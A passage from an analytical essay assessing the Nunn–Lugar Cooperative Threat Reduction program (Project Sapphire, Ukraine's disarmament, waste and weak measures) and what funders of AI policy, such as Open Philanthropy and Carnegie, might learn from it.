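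Many of the cuts in the official tally would have come without American money, because Moscow had already promised them in the START arms control treaty. The Pentagon itself, as quoted by Newman, claimed that the program let Russia reach the treaty's limits "earlier than Russia could achieve unassisted". How much earlier is uncertain. The gain was large if the 40-year estimate that Biden cited in 1991 was even roughly right, but that estimate came from a government that was asking for help.

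According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, besides destroying missiles, the program helped secure weapons storage areas, protect dangerous biological materials, and build a storage site for nuclear material and a plant for destroying chemical weapons. Separately, the State Department ran science centers in Moscow and Kyiv that gave research grants to weapons scientists so that they would not have to sell their knowledge abroad.

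The effect is clearer outside Russia. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were all free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. American money was part of the deal with Ukraine. In January 1994 the United States promised at least $175 million from the program, while Russia supplied reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads. Newman argued that destroying the missiles and silos also "locked in" the result, since a government that changed its mind would have to rebuild them at great expense.

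### Project Sapphire

Project Sapphire is the clearest case of direct effect. In 1993 the government of Kazakhstan told American diplomats about some 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a metal plant near Ust-Kamenogorsk, left over from a Soviet program to make submarine fuel. The uranium was enough for more than twenty bombs and was poorly guarded. In the autumn of 1994 an American team spent several weeks repacking it. Air Force planes then flew it to the United States, and trucks took it to the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

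Project Sapphire moved uranium from a poorly guarded building in newly independent Kazakhstan to Tennessee, so its result doesn't depend on what "deactivated" means. Kazakhstan wanted to get rid of the uranium, and Cooperative Threat Reduction helped pay for the removal. Sapphire is strong evidence for the program. But it happened three years after the Senate vote, and a law passed in mid-1992 would have served just as well, so it provides almost no evidence about the value of the Harvard study.

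### Delays, waste and weak measures

The first complaint about the program was that it was slow. The Pentagon spent only a small part of the money in the first year. It had to take the funds from its own operating accounts, certify each recipient, negotiate a separate agreement for almost every project, and use American firms where it could. The certifications and the preference for American technology caused part of the delay, but they had also helped get the bill through the Senate by reassuring doubters. The officials who ran the program were therefore not to blame for that part of the delay, though it still weakens the claim that speed was the law's great benefit.

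In 1996 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the act "a wasteful and dangerous illusion". It argued, much as Malcolm Wallop had in 1991, that American aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* defended the program as a wise investment that cost under $3 billion over seven years, less than one year of missile defense research and development.

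That is a good reply on cost, but it does not address Russian spending. A better answer is that the United States mostly paid its own contractors and sent equipment rather than cash. Moscow therefore saved money only on work it would otherwise have paid for itself, and in the 1990s it could barely pay its soldiers. The objection is also weak for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which were not building new nuclear arsenals.

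Some of the money went to waste. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid missile fuel. In 2002 its inspector general reported that the plant had no fuel to process, because Russia had used the fuel for space launches. The American negotiators had never obtained a firm commitment from Russia to deliver the fuel.

A more serious problem is that the official measures are weak. Scrapped submarines are easy to count, but the danger that most troubled Carter and his co-authors was theft, and nobody knows how many thefts the program prevented. There is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a complete Soviet warhead, but people did steal nuclear material. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, before the police caught him by chance. His case shows that the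 insider threat was real and that the new law had not yet done anything about it. The Energy Department did much of the later work on locks, fences and accounting at such sites, so that work is missing from the Pentagon's tally.

### Did disarmament leave Ukraine exposed?

The most painful criticism of the program is that it helped disarm a country that Russia later invaded. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for its disarmament, and Ukraine gave up its last warheads in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack, and in 2023 Bill Clinton said he felt terrible about persuading Ukraine to disarm.

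Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a history of Ukraine's disarmament, has given the fullest reply. Ukraine had the weapons on its soil, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had skilled missile engineers and might eventually have taken control, but it could not yet make or maintain the warheads. Most of the missiles were also built to reach the United States, not nearby Russian targets. Trying to keep the weapons would have been expensive and could have isolated a new and nearly bankrupt state just when it most needed recognition and loans. Budjeryn thinks the great failure was the weakness of the promises Ukraine received.

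This argument is convincing for the 1990s, when an attempt to take over the arsenal might have provoked Russia. It does not prove that Ukraine would be worse off today if it had succeeded in taking over the weapons. It also doesn't cover everything the program paid for, such as scrapping Ukrainian heavy bombers that could also have carried conventional weapons. But the decision to disarm came from a bargain among governments. Cooperative Threat Reduction made that bargain cheaper and easier to carry out, and its share of the blame is no larger than its share of the credit.

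### The program today

Cooperation with Russia lasted about two decades. In 2012 Moscow announced that it would not renew the 1992 agreement, partly because it no longer needed the money and disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. A narrower arrangement replaced the agreement in June 2013. At the end of 2014, after the seizure of Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would stop most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material. In 2023 Russia began to station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, 27 years after the last warheads had left. Scrapping the old launchers had made it expensive for Belarus to build its own arsenal, but could not prevent Russia from deploying nuclear weapons there again.

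Cooperative Threat Reduction still exists. In 2003 Congress let the Pentagon use the money outside the former Soviet Union, and the program later helped destroy chemical weapons from Albania, Libya and Syria. Much of its work now is helping other countries detect dangerous diseases and secure their laboratories. Its budget was about $350 million for fiscal 2025, less in real terms than the $400 million Congress allowed in 1991, and the administration asked for a smaller sum for fiscal 2026.

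## What can funders of AI policy work learn from the case?

In late 2020, seven years after Soskis finished his review, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opened with the story of the Nunn–Lugar Act. The piece was about the norms, laws and institutions that affect how AI turns out, especially "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

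The opening gives the foundations a large role as funders of the task force behind the Harvard study. The author quotes Nunn, who recalled in 1995 that Carter's report had an "astounding effect". This is stronger praise than most participants gave the study, though Nunn was speaking four years later. A footnote quotes Carter and Perry on an earlier plan by the senators' aides, which weakens the account in the main text.

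In another footnote, the author explains that he used the act only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He did not mean that AI risks resemble loose nukes or that AI arms control was urgent, so it would be unfair to criticize the post for a bad analogy. But the example matters to the post's argument, because Open Philanthropy needed to believe that successes of this size were possible.

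### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy calls its approach hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will achieve nothing as long as a few achieve enough to make up for the rest. Hamburg similarly called foundations "the venture capital of the nonprofit sector". The 2020 post ends with the caveat that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance as effective as the work behind Nunn–Lugar.

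This approach works well for grants that might fail but much less well for grants that might do harm. In the post's example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing, so it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm, leaving a 40 percent chance of no effect, the average falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

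Open Philanthropy uses the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. The author had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of the organization's other work. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might improve politics by raising economic growth, or leave too little time to develop safeguards.

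Nunn and Lugar had far less trouble choosing a goal. Wallop thought the aid might backfire, but nobody in the debate wanted badly guarded warheads. The case shows how much a funder might achieve once people broadly agree on which outcome is good. It offers little help in choosing a goal for AI policy, which Open Philanthropy found the harder problem.

The grants looked rather like Carnegie's in the 1980s. The post lists 37 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. Many went to university centers and Washington think tanks. The author said there was not yet a concrete list of policy goals.

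Open Philanthropy was less careful with the case later. In *Seven Philanthropic Wins*, Budiman (2024) explained the names of seven rooms in its San Francisco office. The list included Nunn–Lugar, the contraceptive pill and *Sesame Street*, which also began with Carnegie Corporation money. She wrote that the two foundations had "largely aided" the act's inception and success by funding research at Brookings, but she didn't mention the Harvard study. She warned that the long-term effects of deworming programs were uncertain, but gave no such warning about Nunn–Lugar. A short piece about meeting rooms doesn't need a full history, but readers who knew the case only from this piece would think the evidence was firmer than it is.

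### One success, chosen afterwards

Coefficient Giving says it commissioned historians to analyze "major philanthropic success stories". Studying successes is a sensible way to learn how they happen, but it doesn't show how often similar grants succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed. The Nunn–Lugar case would look the same whether one in three programs like Carnegie's produced a major law or only one in three hundred did. Copying Carnegie's program would be a bargain at the first rate and might be a waste of money at the second.

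The wider record of nuclear grants is discouraging. According to a Wilson Center publication, skeptics think many funded projects had "minimal impact" on the policies of nuclear-armed states. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations decided as early as the 1990s that grants had few chances of changing policy much, and withdrew. Jones came to this view even though it had a share in the Nunn–Lugar success, having supported Steinbruner's early work on cooperative security.

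MacArthur has also stopped funding nuclear security. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported a final $30 million in funding through 2023. People in the field disagree about whether the foundation left because of poor results or because its priorities changed.

Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view of the record. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he called philanthropy central to the success of arms control and said that people overlook its results because they measure what happens, not what doesn't. He was right that a war or theft that never happened is easy to forget. But it is also hard to credit anyone with preventing it, and a funder whose grants did nothing could still claim to have done so.

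A fair test of value for money would count the cost of the whole program, not only the study. If 1989 was a typical year for new grants, Carnegie's Avoiding Nuclear War program cost roughly $70 million from 1983 to 1991, and MacArthur and others spent millions more. That total is still small compared with the $400 million that Congress allowed under the Nunn–Lugar Act in the first year alone. Whether the program was worth the money depends on how much difference the grants made.

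In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), the Carnegie officer said that without philanthropy the Nunn–Lugar program would have come much later, if at all. But he was describing his own employer's greatest success, and the other aid bills before Congress in 1991 and 1992 suggest a shorter delay.

### What a funder might copy

The most obvious lesson is to pay for expertise before anyone needs it. Hamburg recalled telling grantees that he did not know when or whether anybody would use their work. After the coup, Carter's team could produce its study in a couple of months because its members already knew the subject.

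The main objection is that shocks change policy and preparation matters much less. *What are examples where extreme risk policies have been successfully implemented?*, a question on an online forum, suggests this as a hypothesis and gives the example of NASA's asteroid tracking program, which followed a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 and two Hollywood films about impacts. The August coup was also such a shock, but the Nunn–Aspin amendment failed after it, so the shock alone was not enough.

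Early funding is therefore partly a bet that a shock will come while the experts are still up to date. Carnegie's grantees had mostly prepared for war between the superpowers, but their knowledge of the arsenals was still useful when the danger changed. Knowledge of particular AI systems goes out of date much faster. This is a reason to fund people who will keep learning, and to expect less from any single report.

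A funder might also try to bring its experts together with legislators, as Carnegie did. The democratic objection is that Hamburg, who was not elected, helped decide which scholars two powerful senators heard. Polls in 1991 also showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union. Hamburg recalled that some people in the 1980s doubted whether a foundation should pay for work that might make it "a pebble in the shoe" of its own government.

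Critics have made the same complaint about AI policy funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI for congressional committees and federal departments. Critics thought the fellows drew attention to speculative disasters and away from harm that AI was already doing. According to the 2020 post, Open Philanthropy supported useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in transformative AI. This partly answers the critics, but the funder still decides which work is useful.

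In 1991 senators at least debated the bill in public, heard Wallop's objections and could have voted no. That is a safeguard, but it works better when legislators know who pays their advisers and also hear from experts whom that funder did not choose.

Hamburg believed that people ignore a warning unless it comes with something useful to do. Carter's briefing offered a remedy, but the Nunn–Aspin amendment had also offered one and failed. Legislators must also be able to defend the remedy to their constituents. In AI policy, a further problem is that a funder in a hurry to offer a remedy may choose one that makes things worse.

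The last lesson is to expect grantees to enter government. Perry and later Carter became secretary of defense, and Laura Holgate, who had worked on the Harvard research, joined the Pentagon in 1993 to help carry out the program. People whose work Open Philanthropy funded have also entered government. Avril Haines, who co-wrote a paper it funded on testing military AI, became director of national intelligence in January 2021. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined the White House staff that year.

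The grants may deserve less credit for this than they appear to. Perry had already held a senior Pentagon job under President Jimmy Carter, and funders tend to pick people who are likely to hold office anyway. Influence of this kind can also end with an administration. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) recounted that Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that three months later the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on AI exports. Nunn–Lugar outlasted several presidents because it was a law with sponsors in both parties. A funder that wants its results to last should probably care more about winning bipartisan support for legislation than about where its grantees work.

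### How AI differs from the Soviet arsenal

The weapons of 1991 were familiar and belonged to a state, whereas wealthy companies build most advanced AI. These companies can afford their own safeguards, and an offer of $400 million would not change their plans much. Governments have to decide whether to require those safeguards. Nunn–Lugar is a poor guide to that decision because it paid a willing government to do something it had already promised.

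Experts also disagree far more about the danger from AI than they did about the danger from Soviet warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three rival views of where AI is heading and says policymakers must act under uncertainty. In the Soviet case, even Kramer and Spring, who doubted that anyone would capture a warhead, accepted how destructive one could be.

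In 1991 money could buy a known remedy, because engineers had been locking up, moving and dismantling warheads for decades. No equally reliable procedure exists for making an advanced AI system safe. Theft of an AI model is also harder to notice than theft of a warhead, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place.

The largest difference is that Soviet officials came to Washington and asked for help, while no rival is asking now. The National Institute for Public Policy noted that the United States has publicly committed itself to winning an AI race. China answered in July 2025 with its own plan for governing AI around the world.

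This may be why there seems to be no developed proposal for a Nunn–Lugar program for AI. The nearest work is about rivals sharing safety techniques. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety technology is hard to share without close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal secrets about its systems. The same problem would affect an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

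American and Chinese scientists already work together to some extent. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), China has been the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers since 2017, though most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The two governments have done much less. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted the talks proposed after the Trump–Xi summit to stay a modest exchange of technical practices, with no arms-control-style deal. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, called proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality.

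All this looks more like 1983, when Carnegie was starting to pay for studies and meetings, than 1991. The lessons about early expertise and patient contact between the two sides therefore apply best. Funders can also introduce experts to legislators, if they are open about it and work with both parties. The advice to bring a remedy is useful only for problems that have one.

### Carnegie Corporation's grants on AI and nuclear weapons

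AI in nuclear command and control is one such problem. The weapons still belong to states, and President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a simple rule to start from in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use them. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reported on a proposal by experts from both countries that builds on this rule.

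Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that rivals may find more room for agreement here than on other AI or nuclear questions. Ordinary arms control is doing badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Carnegie Corporation now funds work on this overlap. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, which responded to one of Carnegie's calls for solutions, set out with two American partners to list specific options for making AI safer in nuclear operations. The project follows Hamburg's advice about remedies fairly closely.

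In December 2025 the foundation approved a two-year grant to the Institute for Security and Technology to train nuclear specialists in AI. The grant description, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025), says that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical fluency to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control. In *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026), the institute announced 26 members, chosen from more than 100 applicants. They include people who already work in government, in the military and civilian agencies.

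The largest recent effort is a group of funders that Carnegie organized in April 2025 with up to $10.2 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) says the foundation promised up to $4 million of this over two years. Its partners were Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the group was particularly interested in AI and space, and that grants were expected to be at least $500,000. Some have been smaller, such as $440,000 for Inter Mediate to work on crisis channels and arms control between nuclear rivals.

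Robichaud, who had moved from Carnegie to Longview, told Axios that people might look back on this as the moment when the field revived. In 2014 he had estimated that Carnegie and MacArthur each gave about $10 million a year to nuclear work. With MacArthur gone, the consortium's $10.2 million over two years replaces at most about half of what MacArthur used to give.
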